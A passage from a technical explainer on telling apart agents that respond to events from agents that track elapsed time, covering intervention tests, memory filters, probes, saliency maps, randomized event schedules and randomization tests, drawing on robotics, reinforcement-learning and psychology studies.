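To add pauses, they repeated a single image in the remembered history while the time stamps advanced. In the stronger version, 80% of training examples contained one to three pauses of up to 30 seconds. In the weaker version, 30% contained one or two pauses of up to 5 seconds. They trained these policies on a second machine, along with a comparison policy trained on demonstrations without added pauses.

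| Policy | PickXtimes: none / 5-second pauses | SwingXtimes: none / 5-second pauses |
|---|---|---|
| No added pauses | 32 / 16 | 46 / 11 |
| Weaker version | 39 / 19 | 48 / 12 |
| Stronger version | 24 / 25 | 19 / 10 |

The stronger version no longer did worse with pauses on PickXtimes, but only because it had become worse without them. On a separate set of uninterrupted episodes, it succeeded 17 times on PickXtimes and 20 on SwingXtimes, compared with 45 and 44 for the policy without added pauses. Almost all of the drop came in episodes that required two or more repetitions. The weaker version kept more of its ability to count, but lost some of it on PickXtimes, and it did no better under pauses.

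Zhang and An had expected this training to fix the problem with ordinary pauses. After seeing the results, they proposed that the policy had relied on time to count, and that the training made time less reliable without teaching the policy to recognize repetitions. Consistent with this, a faster clock no longer hurt the stronger version. But the added pauses also crowded the memory and may have slowed learning, so the explanation remains uncertain. The result shows only that these two ways of adding pauses failed for this memory design, and it doesn't rule out that varied timing could help.

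### Indexing memory by events

The second fix keeps the trained policy and filters what enters its memory. Zhang and An's filter works as follows:

1. It compares the robot's position and the rest of the scene with the images already in memory.
2. If the robot has returned to an earlier position, the scene is unchanged, and the robot has not gripped, released or pressed against anything in between, it reduces the whole excursion to one image.
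3. If the robot stays still, it keeps the first five images and drops the rest.
4. It renumbers the time stamps so that they count only the images it has kept.

The filter at least doubled the stamped policy's success under each null event they tried, without any retraining.

| Condition | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PickXtimes, no null event | 41 | 36 |
| PickXtimes, pauses | 17 | 34 |
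| PickXtimes, fidgets | 16 | 33 |
| SwingXtimes, no null event | 48 | 48 |
| SwingXtimes, pauses | 10 | 30 |
| SwingXtimes, air-grasps | 13 | 43 |

This recovers about 70% of the successes lost to pauses on PickXtimes and about half on SwingXtimes. A simpler filter that only drops still images also helped the released policy after pauses, but not after fidgets or air-grasps that returned to their starting position.

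The rule can fail because a real repetition can also bring everything back to where it was. In PickXtimes, the robot puts the cube down, lifts its arm and then comes back to the cube for the next pick. The filter may delete the lift as though nothing had happened, and the robot then repeats it. On a separate set of 150 uninterrupted PickXtimes episodes, the filter reduced the released policy's successes from 139 to 120. It caused extra repetitions, which this policy never made in uninterrupted episodes without the filter. Total successes on the other 15 tasks hardly changed.

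The filter also helped little with random short stops, which Zhang and An consider the most likely interruption on a working robot. Success rose only from 20 to 27 on PickXtimes and from 17 to 24 on SwingXtimes, and both gains could be due to chance. Each stop begins with a brief slowdown that the rule doesn't classify as idle, and the five images it keeps from every stop accumulate.

Deleting waits from the robot's memory is also the wrong fix when the task depends on time. In StopCube, for instance, the robot must press a button exactly when a moving cube reaches a target, and in most demonstrations it first hovers over the button for about 10 seconds. That wait is part of the task, so deleting it would discard information the robot needs.

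### How far these results reach

Zhang and An ran all their tests in simulation and scripted every null event. They did not measure how often real robots pause without warning. Their filter also relies on signals from the simulator, such as an exact outline of the robot and noise-free contact forces, so it is useful for testing their explanation but not ready for use on a real robot.

Small differences in the researchers' tables mean little, because two runs of the same policy under the same condition differed by as many as 8 successes out of 50, and retraining a policy changed its PickXtimes score by up to 12. The main effects are much larger, and they appeared again when the researchers trained the stamped and unstamped policies from a second random seed. They trained each of the other policies, including both versions with added pauses, only once. They examined the causes in detail for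 only one family of policies, so the explanations for SimpleMemVLA and LTM-π are less certain.

They looked for the same problem in a second benchmark, MIKASA-Robo. In one of its tasks, a light blinks up to five times and the robot must then press a button the same number of times. More blinks take longer, so a policy could infer the number from the length of the display. The policy they trained succeeded in 24 of 50 episodes, and in 23 of 50 when they hid the light. When they made the display last 50 steps regardless of the number of blinks, it succeeded in only 6. Five of those six were episodes with five blinks, whose displays normally last almost 50 steps.

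The policy seems to time the display instead of counting blinks. But Zhang and An had decided beforehand to draw conclusions only if the policy succeeded in at least 60% of ordinary episodes, and it succeeded in 48%. They planned to train another policy on displays whose length did not depend on the number of blinks, but never ran that experiment.

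## Which tests on a trained agent separate the event from the clock?

Inserting pauses is a suitable test for a robot that should be counting repetitions. When an agent seems to react to a single event, such as an alarm, a researcher can test this more directly by changing when the event happens and observing when the agent acts, without further training. The result is informative only if the candidate policies would act at different times, so it helps to write down when each would act before running the test.

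### Predictions for the alarm example

In training, the alarm sounds at step τ = 50 and the episode ends at step T = 100. The alarm policy leaves at step τ + 2, the step-count policy at step 52 and the countdown policy at step T − 48. As in the earlier table, if only the alarm or only the episode limit moves, two of the policies still leave at the same step, so the researcher should move both. With the alarm at step 70 and the limit at step 140, the policies leave at steps 72, 52 and 92.

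The table adds four more tests. It splits the step-count policy in two, because an agent may count steps in its memory or read a timer on the wall. The countdown policy reads a display of the steps remaining. Steps are numbered from the start of the environment's run.

| Test | Alarm | Own step count | Wall timer | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training schedule | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Alarm moved to step 70 | 72 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
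| Limit moved to step 140 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 92 |
| Alarm at 70 and limit at 140 | 72 | 52 | 52 | 92 |
| No alarm | never | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Extra alarm at step 20 | 22 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Agent switched on 20 steps late | 52 | 72 | 52 | 52 |
| Timer and countdown display 20 steps fast | 52 | 52 | 32 | 32 |

Two rows together can separate all four policies, though no single row does. Moving both the alarm and the limit leaves only the two step-count policies indistinguishable, and switching the agent on late separates those. Real agents don't always leave at the same step, so these changes in timing should be large compared with the agent's normal variation.

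### What each test can establish

Omitting the alarm shows whether the agent needs it in order to leave. If the agent leaves at step 52 of a silent episode, the alarm can't be the cause. Elapsed time is then the leading explanation, although another event that always happens at step 50, such as a flicker of the lights, could also be the cause.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran an omission test on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs to the right and earns a reward for touching a coin. They trained agents with the coin always at the far end of the level, then made the coin invisible but kept its reward. The agents earned almost the same reward as before, so they were running to the end of the level and touching the coin only if it was in their way. The coin marked a place rather than a time, but the same logic applies to time.

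Sounding an extra alarm at step 20 shows whether the alarm alone makes the agent leave. If the agent leaves at step 22, neither a step count nor a countdown can explain it. Moving the alarm combines omission and insertion, since it removes the alarm from its usual time and adds one at an unusual time. This is efficient, but it can miss a policy that depends on both the alarm and the time.

Switching the agent on late is like a no-op start of known length. If the agent leaves 20 steps later than usual, it is counting from the moment it took control. If it still leaves at step 52, it could be following the alarm, the timer or the countdown.

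Changing the episode length shows whether the agent uses the time remaining, but only if the agent can tell how long the episode is.

The most specific test alters only the clock signal and keeps the alarm, the room and the limit the same, but it works only on agents that receive a clock signal. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, tested two robot policies whose memory receives the measured time between observations. In one simulated task, a cue appears for 0.6 seconds at a random moment, and the robot must cross a passage between 6 and 9 seconds after the cue first appears.

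The researchers then misreported the intervals, without retraining the policies or changing the real timing. When they doubled the reported intervals, the robot tried to cross earlier, and when they halved them, it tried to cross later. This happened in all 50 paired trials with both policies. Success fell to zero, from 99% for one policy and 88% for the other.

So these robots time their crossing by the clock they receive. But this test can't show whether they count from the cue or from the start of the episode, because a clock running at double speed would make either kind of robot cross early. Setting the clock ahead by a constant amount, as in the last row of the table, separates them. An agent that acts when the clock reads 52 will leave 20 steps early. An agent that notes the reading when the alarm sounds and waits for it to rise by 2 will leave on time, because both readings are ahead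 by the same amount.

### The two-by-two design

An agent may depend on both the alarm and the elapsed time, like the one described earlier that leaves once the alarm has sounded and at least 52 steps have passed. Such an agent will seem to follow only the alarm if a test omits the alarm or moves it later.

A two-by-two design detects this policy. The researcher varies whether the alarm sounds and whether the test is at the usual time (step 50) or an unusual one (step 20), then records whether the agent leaves two steps later. The table also includes an agent that leaves at step 52 or two steps after the alarm, whichever comes first.

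| Policy | Usual time, alarm | Usual time, no alarm | Unusual time, alarm | Unusual time, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | leaves | stays | leaves | stays |
| Step count | leaves | leaves | stays | stays |
| Needs both | leaves | stays | stays | stays |
| Either is enough | leaves | leaves | leaves | stays |

The design needs only three kinds of episode, with the alarm at step 50, at step 20, or not at all. The episode without an alarm fills both "no alarm" columns, because the researcher can check it at steps 22 and 52. The unusual alarm time should be early, because a step counter would already have left by step 80. The policy that needs both conditions would also respond to an alarm that late, just as a policy that needs only the alarm would.

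Countdown agents give the same results as step counters here, so the researcher still has to vary the limit to tell those two apart.

Trained agents often act with some probability, so the cells will usually contain percentages. The interaction measures how much the effect of the alarm depends on the time:

interaction = (alarm − no alarm, at the usual time) − (alarm − no alarm, at the unusual time)

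The interaction is 0 for a pure alarm policy and for a pure step count, 1 for a policy that leaves only when both cues are present, and −1 for a policy that leaves when either is present. Suppose an agent leaves in 95%, 30%, 50% and 5% of episodes, in the order of the table's columns. The alarm raises its chance of leaving by 65 points at the usual time and by 45 points at the unusual time, so the interaction is 20 points. Without the alarm, the usual time still raises the chance by 25 points. Both cues affect this agent, so it would be wrong to call it simply event-triggered or clock-triggered.

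### Longer episodes and missed events

Changing the episode length can be misleading, because a longer episode may contain events that never happened in training. Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld is an example. The agent moves around a fully visible 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Collecting an apple adds 1 point, and being caught by a monster subtracts 1. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterward.

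Agents trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps were all tested for 200 steps. Those trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps.

A failure to respond to the monsters' absence explains this behavior better than a habit tied to the clock. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents had little experience of a grid without them. An agent that always preferred shields would have done about as well in training as one that preferred them only while monsters remained. The longer test changed both the step number and the presence of monsters, and the agent may have been responding to neither.

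The agents trained on 100 steps provide some evidence that unfamiliar step numbers were not the problem. They had never seen steps 101 to 200 either, yet they behaved almost exactly like the agents trained on 200 steps. Shah and colleagues attribute this similarity to the monster-free grids that the 100-step agents encountered in training.

The agents trained on 25 steps could still be using a clock. They seem to have had an LSTM, which could count steps, and the researchers did not test for a clock. The two-by-two design could settle the question. A researcher could start some episodes with no monsters, and in others keep replacing the monsters until step 150. If the agent prefers shields in a grid without monsters even at step 5, it doesn't need a clock to make this mistake. If it prefers apples in such a grid at step 5 but shields at step 100, elapsed time affects its choice.

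The alarm example avoids this problem. With the alarm at step 70 and the limit at step 140, the agent leaves by step 92 under every policy, before it reaches any step it did not see in training.

### Could an unusual event time confuse any agent?

The main objection to these tests is that moving the alarm from step 50, where it occurred in training, to step 20 might disrupt any agent, even one that responds to the alarm rather than to elapsed time. The agent's failure would show only that the timing was unfamiliar. Researchers can often answer this objection by using matched controls and checking the direction of the error.

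A matched control repeats the strange event but removes the suspected cause. Zhang and An did this by hiding the robot's pauses from its memory. For an agent that reads a wall timer, a researcher could sound the alarm at step 20 in two conditions, once with the timer correct and once with it 30 steps fast, so that it reads 50. If the agent leaves promptly only when the timer reads 50, the early alarm isn't what delays it in the other condition.

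The direction of the error helps because a clock predicts a particular mistake, while confusion predicts only that the agent will do worse. A researcher can place the alarm and the limit at several different steps and fit the formula

departure step = a + b × τ + c × T

For an alarm follower, b is close to 1 and c is close to 0. For a step counter, both are close to 0. For a countdown agent, b is close to 0 and c is close to 1. A confused agent's departures would probably be scattered and fit none of these patterns well. Plotting the departures is also useful, because an agent that needs both the alarm and 52 steps leaves at step 52 when the alarm is early, but leaves in response to the alarm when it is late.

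Liang and colleagues' results pass this test. If confusion were equally likely to make a robot cross early or late, the chance that all 50 trials would shift in the predicted direction would be about one in a quadrillion.

Another useful check is whether the agent is still competent. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which looks like confusion. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered skillfully around obstacles and followed its partner, even as it lost points. An agent that walks smoothly to the exit at step 52 of a silent episode is similarly unlikely to be confused.

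These answers don't work when confusion and a real policy would produce the same behavior. An agent that stays in a silent room may be waiting for the alarm or may have frozen. Sounding the alarm later in the same episode would help distinguish the two, because an agent that was waiting should then leave.

A drop in success is also weak evidence if the researcher doesn't know what kind of errors caused it. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to match the speed of a target that had disappeared from view. Success with one policy fell from 56% to 13% when they halved the reported intervals and to 33% when they doubled them. We can't tell from the success rates alone whether the robot misjudged the target's speed in the way we would expect from each change or whether unfamiliar intervals disrupted it generally.

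Finally, the test may change things that matter besides the one the researcher meant to change. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) calls this a "fat-hand" intervention. If the agent normally drifts toward the door during the first 50 steps, it will be farther away at step 20 than at step 50. If the alarm sounds at step 20, the agent may respond at once and still not reach the exit by step 22. Recording when the agent turns toward the door, as well as when it leaves, would reduce this problem.

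### Can probes find a clock inside the agent?

Researchers can also look for a clock in the agent's internal activity, often with a probe, which is a simple formula fitted to predict a quantity such as elapsed time from a network's activations. If the probe predicts well on new episodes, the activations contain that information, but the agent may not use it. For example, the agents studied by Lin and colleagues tracked elapsed time even in a task that didn't require it.

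Units that seem tuned to time may also owe little to training. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) reports that, in an agent trained on a task that involved comparing durations, 21.0% of units became active at particular moments and another 61.8% had activity that rose or fell steadily. But the part of the network that governs how its internal state changes over time stayed nearly the same during training, so these patterns came largely from the network's initial design.

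A fixed schedule creates another problem for probes. If the alarm always sounds at step 50, a probe can perfectly predict the time since the alarm even from a network that tracks only elapsed time. The researcher has to vary the event time and check whether the probe does better than elapsed time alone. Liang and colleagues did this in the passage task. Elapsed time predicted the time since the cue with an average error of 0.83 seconds, while a probe of one policy's memory had an error of 0.04 seconds, so that memory recorded when the cue had appeared.

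The robot had a 3-second window for crossing, so a policy that always crossed at the same well-chosen time might often have succeeded. High success on the task is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the robot timed its crossing from the cue. The probe result makes this more likely, though it doesn't prove that the robot used the information the probe detected.

To show that an agent uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change the internal activity that carries it and see whether the agent's actions change. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, studied Octo-Small, a robot policy that receives the current camera image and the previous one. Their probes could recover information about the previous image at every layer after the first. Replacing the activations for that image with those from another episode changed the robot's action by 0.356 on their scale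 at the first layer, but by only 0.045 at layer 6 and not at all at the last layer.

Some of this decline is expected, because activations replaced near the end of the network have few layers left through which to influence the action. But the probe results alone would not have shown the decline. Liao and Cao also found that almost everything the probes could recover about the previous image was already in the current one. They studied images, not clocks, but both problems also apply to a probe for time.

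As a control, Liao and Cao replaced an episode's activations with its own activations. This appeared to change the action by about 0.15 because the policy's actions are partly random, so they subtracted that amount from their results.

A drop in performance after disabling units that seem to track time does not alone show that an agent relies on a clock. Lin and colleagues disabled such units in agents with 128 recurrent units, in a task that required timing and one that did not. In both tasks, this reduced performance about as much as disabling the same number of random units.

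They also hid the units' activity from the layers that choose actions and estimate value, while the rest of the recurrent network ran normally. Performance then fell only when many more units were hidden. Most of the harm from disabling units therefore came from disrupting the network's overall activity rather than from losing those units' signals.

*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* uses the size of each unit's connection to the interval-marking action to identify which units matter for it. Large connections make it plausible that the agent's rhythm drives the action, but changing the rhythm to see whether the action changes would be a stronger test.

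A better intervention would change the agent's count without switching anything off. In the alarm example, a researcher could copy the agent's memory from step 45 of one episode into step 25 of another. Both moments come before the alarm, so neither memory contains a trace of it. An agent that counts steps in its memory should leave 20 steps early, at step 32, while one that follows the alarm should still wait for it. As a control, the researcher could copy in the memory from step 25 of a different episode, which should not change the departure time.

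The 2026 robot studies come close to this. Zhang and An rewrote the time stamps in a robot's memory, and Liang and colleagues altered the intervals that drive theirs. But both teams had supplied the clock, so they knew where to find it, and neither edited a count that the network had learned to keep.

### What saliency maps can and cannot show

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influence an agent. Greydanus and colleagues made theirs by blurring one small patch of the current frame at a time and measuring how much the agent's preferences among actions changed. In all three games of the experiment with planted hint pixels, the maps clearly distinguished agents that relied on the hints from control agents. This is good evidence that saliency maps can detect reliance on a visible cue, which could include an on-screen timer.

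Saliency maps are much less useful for detecting a step count held in the agent's memory. The blur affects only the current frame, so an agent that counts its own steps could rely heavily on time without the map showing it. Greydanus and colleagues also tried shrinking the values in the agent's memory by 1%. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, this had the most effect just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, because the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also doesn't show what the memory contains.

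Researchers can easily read too much into a saliency map, even when the cue is visible. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of a game and checking whether the maps and the agent's behavior changed as expected.

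A *Breakout* agent's map highlighted a gap in the bricks, and one explanation was that the agent had learned to aim at it. When the researchers moved the bricks and the gap sideways, the highlighting changed in strength, so it depended on where the gap was. In the maze game *Amidar*, the highlighting on an enemy had almost no relation to its distance from the player, even when the researchers moved the enemy closer or farther away. This counts against the explanation that the agent watched for nearby enemies.

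The remaining case, the *Amidar* agent, is closest to the problem of a hidden clock. Its maps often highlighted the score as strongly as the player's character. Because the game is deterministic and the score rises during play, the agent might have been using the score to look up its next move. The researchers tested this by freezing the score, making it count down, resetting it to zero every few steps, or replacing it with random numbers.

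These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, often because it died early, so the displayed score affected its play. But the maps highlighted the score about as strongly after each change as before. They had identified a cue the agent used, but only changing the display showed how much its play depended on that cue.

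## How should event times be randomized?

A researcher can randomize event times after training to find out what an agent has learned, or during training to change what it learns. Suppose an agent leaves a room at step 52, and a researcher suspects that it is responding to elapsed time rather than to an alarm. The researcher trains a new agent with the alarm at random steps, and the new agent leaves when the alarm sounds. The original agent may still be responding to elapsed time. To test the original agent, the researcher has to keep its weights fixed and change when the alarm sounds.

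The schedule matters most in training, because a learning agent can pick up any pattern in it. An agent with fixed weights, whose memory is cleared between episodes, can't learn the test schedule, so the researcher can choose the most informative test times.

### Fitting a line to the departures

The formula from the last section summarizes a whole set of test episodes. With B for the step at which the agent leaves, it is

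B = a + bτ + cT

The three policies in the alarm example give these values:

| What the agent follows | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Elapsed time | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| A countdown | −48 | 0 | 1 |

The alarm time and the time limit have to vary independently, or the fit can't separate b from c. Testing every alarm time with every time limit ensures that they do.

A slope b between 0 and 1 has several possible explanations. An agent that follows the alarm in 70% of episodes and otherwise leaves at step 52 has a slope of about 0.7. An agent that always follows the alarm but reacts faster when it comes late has a slope just below 1. For example, if its delay shrinks steadily from 6 steps for an alarm at step 21 to 2 steps for one at step 80, the slope is 0.93.

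Dropping episodes in which the agent leaves before the alarm can make an agent that ignores the alarm seem to respond to it. Suppose such an agent leaves at a random step between 21 and 80. If the researcher keeps only the episodes in which the alarm came first, the average departure step is (τ + 80)/2, where τ is the alarm step, so departure rises with τ at a slope of 0.5. If the researcher keeps all the episodes and records the step at which the alarm was due in each, the slope is 0.

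Green and Luce (1971), in *Detection of auditory signals presented at random times*, describe a related bias. Three students pressed a button when they heard a tone, but sometimes pressed before it came. The trials in which the tone came first therefore had shorter waits than the schedule as a whole. Green and Luce recorded the early presses and their times separately.

*Volitional control of vocalizations in corvid songbirds* (Brecht, Hage and colleagues, 2019) used a similar regression to check whether crows were responding to a signal or to elapsed time. Three crows waited 1 to 5 seconds for a blue square and then had to call within 3 seconds. A good hit rate could not rule out a timing strategy, because a crow that always called 4 seconds after the trial began would have been on time for every wait of up to 4 seconds. But that crow's reaction time would have fallen by one second for every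 extra second of waiting.

The crows' reaction times were not significantly related to the length of the wait (p = 0.091), but with only three birds, that is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that the wait explained only 1.3% of the variation in reaction time, whereas it would have explained nearly all of it for a crow that called at a fixed time.

### A mixed policy that an average would hide

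An agent might leave two steps after the alarm or at step 60, whichever comes first. If a researcher runs one episode with the alarm at each step from 21 to 80, the agent leaves before the alarm in 20 of the 60 episodes, because the alarm in those episodes comes at step 61 or later.

Its average departure is step 48.3, compared with 52.5 for an agent that always follows the alarm. This small difference could suggest that the agent just leaves a little early. The regression is not much more informative. The best straight line, roughly B = 13.8 + 0.68τ, explains 90% of the variation in departures. A researcher who saw only these numbers might conclude that the agent follows the alarm about two-thirds of the time.

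In a plot of B against τ, B rises one step for each step of τ until τ reaches 58, then stays at 60. An agent that switched at random between the alarm and the clock would produce points on two lines across the whole range. If the tests had stopped at step 58, the agent would have appeared to follow the alarm perfectly, so the range of test times matters.

The timing of early responses was also informative in Green and Luce's experiment. In one part, they asked the students to press before the tone in a set share of trials, from 2% to 75%. At first the students reached the higher shares by pressing straight after the warning lights that began each trial. This was obvious from the timing of the early presses, though it would not have been clear from their share alone, and Green and Luce told the students to stop.

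### Why a random schedule can still be predictable

Suppose a designer trains an agent with the alarm equally likely at each step from 21 to 80. No step is favored when the episode begins, but as the silence continues, fewer possible steps remain. The hazard, which is the probability that the alarm sounds now given that it has not sounded yet, is

hazard at step t = 1 / (81 − t)

If the alarm has not sounded yet, the chance that it sounds at the current step starts at 1/60, rises to 1/11 by step 70, and reaches 1 at step 80. An agent that has counted the steps therefore knows at step 80 that the alarm is about to sound. This gives it a good reason to move closer to the door as time passes, even if it waits for the alarm before leaving.

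The agent may not even need the alarm at the end. The rule "leave two steps after the alarm, or at step 82 in any case" produces the same behavior as the alarm policy in all 60 training episodes, so training on this schedule can't penalize the extra clause. That clause would make the agent leave at step 82 even if no alarm had sounded.

To keep the hazard flat, the designer can sound the alarm with probability 1/30 at every step from 21 onward until it has sounded. The alarm time then follows a geometric distribution:

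P(τ = t) = (1/30) × (29/30)^(t − 21)

The chance of an alarm at the next step is the same however long the agent has waited. The drawback is that some episodes have no alarm. If the designer stops the process after step 80, the probability of no alarm is (29/30)^60, or about 13%.

Redrawing the alarm time whenever it falls after step 80 ensures that every episode has an alarm, but it also brings back the rising hazard, as the table shows.

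| Silent until step | Equally likely steps | Geometric, silence allowed | Geometric, redrawn to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 70 | 9.1% | 3.3% | 10.7% |
| 79 | 50% | 3.3% | 51% |
| 80 | 100% | 3.3% | 100% |

Sounding the alarm at step 80 in all the leftover episodes is no better, because the hazard stays flat through step 79 and then jumps to 1 at step 80.

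Including episodes in which the alarm never sounds helps only if leaving the room during them lowers the agent's score. The scoring used earlier rewards only a departure exactly two steps after the alarm, so the agent scores zero in a silent episode whatever it does. The designer therefore has to reward staying or penalize leaving in silent episodes.

Even the geometric schedule gives the agent some information about time. The hazard is zero before step 21 and after step 80, so the agent could learn to ignore the room outside those steps. Running the process from step 1 to the end of the episode removes most of this information.

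The geometric schedule's flat hazard also makes early alarms more common. More than half sound by step 41, and a policy that always leaves at step 23 is right in 3.3% of episodes, compared with 1.7% for the best fixed step under the equally likely schedule. The gap matters more if the agent may leave at any of ten steps after the alarm, because the best fixed departure then succeeds 29% of the time under the geometric schedule and 17% under the equally likely one.

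These properties suggest using different schedules for training and testing. In training, a flat hazard with some silent episodes gives the agent little reason to count steps. In testing, evenly spread alarm times are better because they put the alarm in the last 20 steps, where the mixed policy becomes detectable, in a third of episodes, compared with only 13% under the geometric schedule.

### What reaction-time experiments show about hazard

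Psychologists have faced this problem for more than a century. In a typical experiment, a warning signal is followed by a wait, called the foreperiod, and then a target that the person responds to as fast as possible. If the wait never varied, people could time their response from the warning. Niemi and Näätänen's 1981 review, *Foreperiod and simple reaction time*, is a standard reference on these experiments. *The illusion of orientation repulsion is weakened in a temporally more predictable visual target* (2025) still uses several equally likely waits.

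*Outlines of a multiple trace theory of temporal preparation* (Los, Kruijne and Meeter, 2014) gives an example with four equally likely waits of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The hazard, which is the chance that the event happens at a given moment if it hasn't happened yet, is 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 at those times. People typically respond faster after longer waits, so they evidently use elapsed time even though the schedule is random. When shorter waits are more common, by just enough to keep the hazard constant, reaction time is about the same after every wait.

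Researchers sometimes call a schedule of equally likely waits unpredictable, which can mislead. *Tracking Temporal Hazard in the Human Electroencephalogram Using a Forward Encoding Model* (2018) describes a condition with 25 equally likely waits as "nonpredictive", but explains that people should still increasingly expect the target as time passes.

Green and Luce used the continuous version of the flat schedule, an exponential distribution. They approximated it with a table of 256 equally likely delays, the longest of which was 6.54 times the average. Every trial therefore had a tone scheduled, and the hazard rose sharply only in the rare trials that lasted close to the longest delay. A designer who can run long episodes could do the same, which in the alarm example would mean allowing alarms up to about 196 steps after the process begins. Green and Luce found that reaction time depended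 largely on the average wait in a set of trials rather than the actual wait in each one, as we would expect if people could not use elapsed time to predict the tone.

Hazard only partly explains how people prepare. Los and colleagues point out that people respond more slowly when the previous trial's wait was longer than the current one, although the hazard is the same on every trial. They propose that each trial leaves a memory of when the person held back and when they responded, and that these memories together shape later preparation. According to *On the nonlinearity of the foreperiod effect* (2024), researchers still disagree about which explanation is right.

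Because previous trials can affect behavior, a researcher testing an artificial agent has reason to clear its memory between test episodes and present the alarm times in random order. If the agent's memory has to carry over, or the agent keeps learning during the test, the researcher can add the previous alarm time to the regression to check whether it predicts behavior.

### Adding episodes with no event

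Experimental psychologists call a trial with no target a catch trial. Catch trials can reveal people who respond without waiting for the target, and they also change the hazard.

*The effects of brief variable foreperiods on simple reaction time* (1989) reports an experiment with five random waits between 300 and 700 milliseconds, in which either none or 10% of the trials were catch trials, with no target. As the wait lengthened, reaction time fell in a straight line without catch trials and along a curve with them. The paper concludes that the results are consistent with people tracking the momentary probability of the target. If the five waits were equally common, the hazard (the chance that a target that has not yet appeared will appear now) rose from 18% at the first wait to 64% at the last with catch trials, and reached 100% without them. Adding a few catch trials to an even schedule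 therefore does not make the hazard flat.

A larger share of catch trials had a larger effect in *Fragile temporal prediction in patients with schizophrenia is related to minimal self disorders* (2017), which used waits of 400 and 1,000 milliseconds. People responded 13 milliseconds faster after the long wait than after the short one when there were no catch trials, but 6 milliseconds slower when 25% of the trials were catch trials.

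If the two waits were equally common, the hazard in the second condition still rose, from 37.5% at the short wait to 60% at the long one, so hazard alone would not predict the slowing. The memories that Los and colleagues describe might explain it, because on a catch trial the person holds back through both possible moments. An experimenter could keep the hazard flat at 50% with 25% catch trials by using the short wait in half of all trials and the long one in a quarter.

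Brecht and colleagues made 20% of their trials catch trials, in which the blue square never appeared. A crow calling at a fixed time would have called in these trials too, but none of the three crows called in any catch trial over ten sessions each. This result supports the idea that the birds were waiting for a signal much more strongly than the regression does.

Pigeons on a different task show what timed behavior looks like when the event is missing. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (2021) describes training in which the first peck after, say, a minute earns food. When some trials omit the food, the average pecking rate peaks close to the time the food would normally come. An agent that leaves a silent room near step 52 shows the same pattern. Its departure times should be plotted over many silent episodes, because departures clustered around step 52 and random departures at a steady rate could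 produce the same overall rate of leaving.

### Testing a few episodes or a single run

A researcher can run thousands of episodes in a simulator but perhaps only a handful on a physical robot. Psychologists and clinicians have a similar difficulty when they study a single patient. They may measure a symptom repeatedly, introduce a treatment partway through, and compare the measurements before and after. If the patient was already improving, the later measurements will look better even if the treatment did nothing.

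Edgington proposed in 1975 that researchers start the treatment at a randomly chosen time. Michiels and Onghena (2018), in *Randomized single-case AB phase designs*, explain the method with an invented example of 26 measurements. Requiring at least three measurements before the treatment starts and three after leaves 21 possible starting points. The researcher picks one at random, in this case the 13th measurement. The average score is 4.07 points higher after the treatment starts than before. The researcher then uses the same data to compute the difference for each of the other 20 starting points. None is as large, so the p value is 1/21, or 0.048.

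This procedure is a randomization test. Edgington (1980), in *Validity of Randomization Tests for one-Subject Experiments*, examines why it is valid for a single subject. The reasoning is that if the treatment had no effect, the measurements would have been the same whichever starting point the researcher had drawn, so that starting point would be no more likely than any other to give the largest difference.

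Michiels and Onghena show how the randomization test handles a trend caused only by time. If ten scores rise from 1 to 10 and the treatment starts after the fifth, an ordinary t test gives p = 0.0011, so the treatment appears to work. But the average scores before and after the start differ by 5 wherever the start falls, so the randomization test gives p = 1. The same would happen with an agent that walks steadily faster throughout an episode, because it would be faster after any moment than before it, not just after the alarm.

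For several episodes of the alarm example, the test could work as follows:

1. Draw a random alarm step for each episode and record when the agent leaves.
2. Count the episodes in which it leaves exactly two steps after the alarm.
3. Keep the departures as they are, draw new alarm steps from the same schedule, and count again.
4. Repeat this many times. The p value is the share of counts at least as high as the real one.

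Very few episodes may be enough if the agent responds precisely. With 60 equally likely alarm steps, an agent that ignores the alarm has at most a 1 in 60 chance of leaving exactly two steps after it. The chance of doing so in five episodes in a row is less than one in 700 million.

A small p value shows that the alarm affects the departure, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the clock. The mixed policy that leaves by step 60 would also easily produce a small p value, so the researcher still needs the plot and the silent episodes.

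The test is less useful when an event changes behavior only slightly. In simulations, Michiels and Onghena found that a single run with one random starting point had enough statistical power only when the effect was large and there were many measurements. Levin, Ferron and Gafurov (2023), in *Improved Randomization Tests for a Class of Single-Case Intervention Designs*, found that also randomizing which condition comes first can markedly increase power. This would suit an event that lasts, such as a warning light, which could be on at the start of some runs and turn off partway through.

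### When the event should start a clock

Some tasks require an agent to both respond to an event and keep time. In the passage task of Liang and colleagues, for example, a cue appears at a random moment and the robot has to cross between 6 and 9 seconds later. The right policy has a slope of b = 1, because delaying the cue should delay the crossing by the same amount, and an intercept a of between 6 and 9 seconds. A slope of 1 therefore shows that the agent times its action from the event, but doesn't rule out that the agent is tracking elapsed time.

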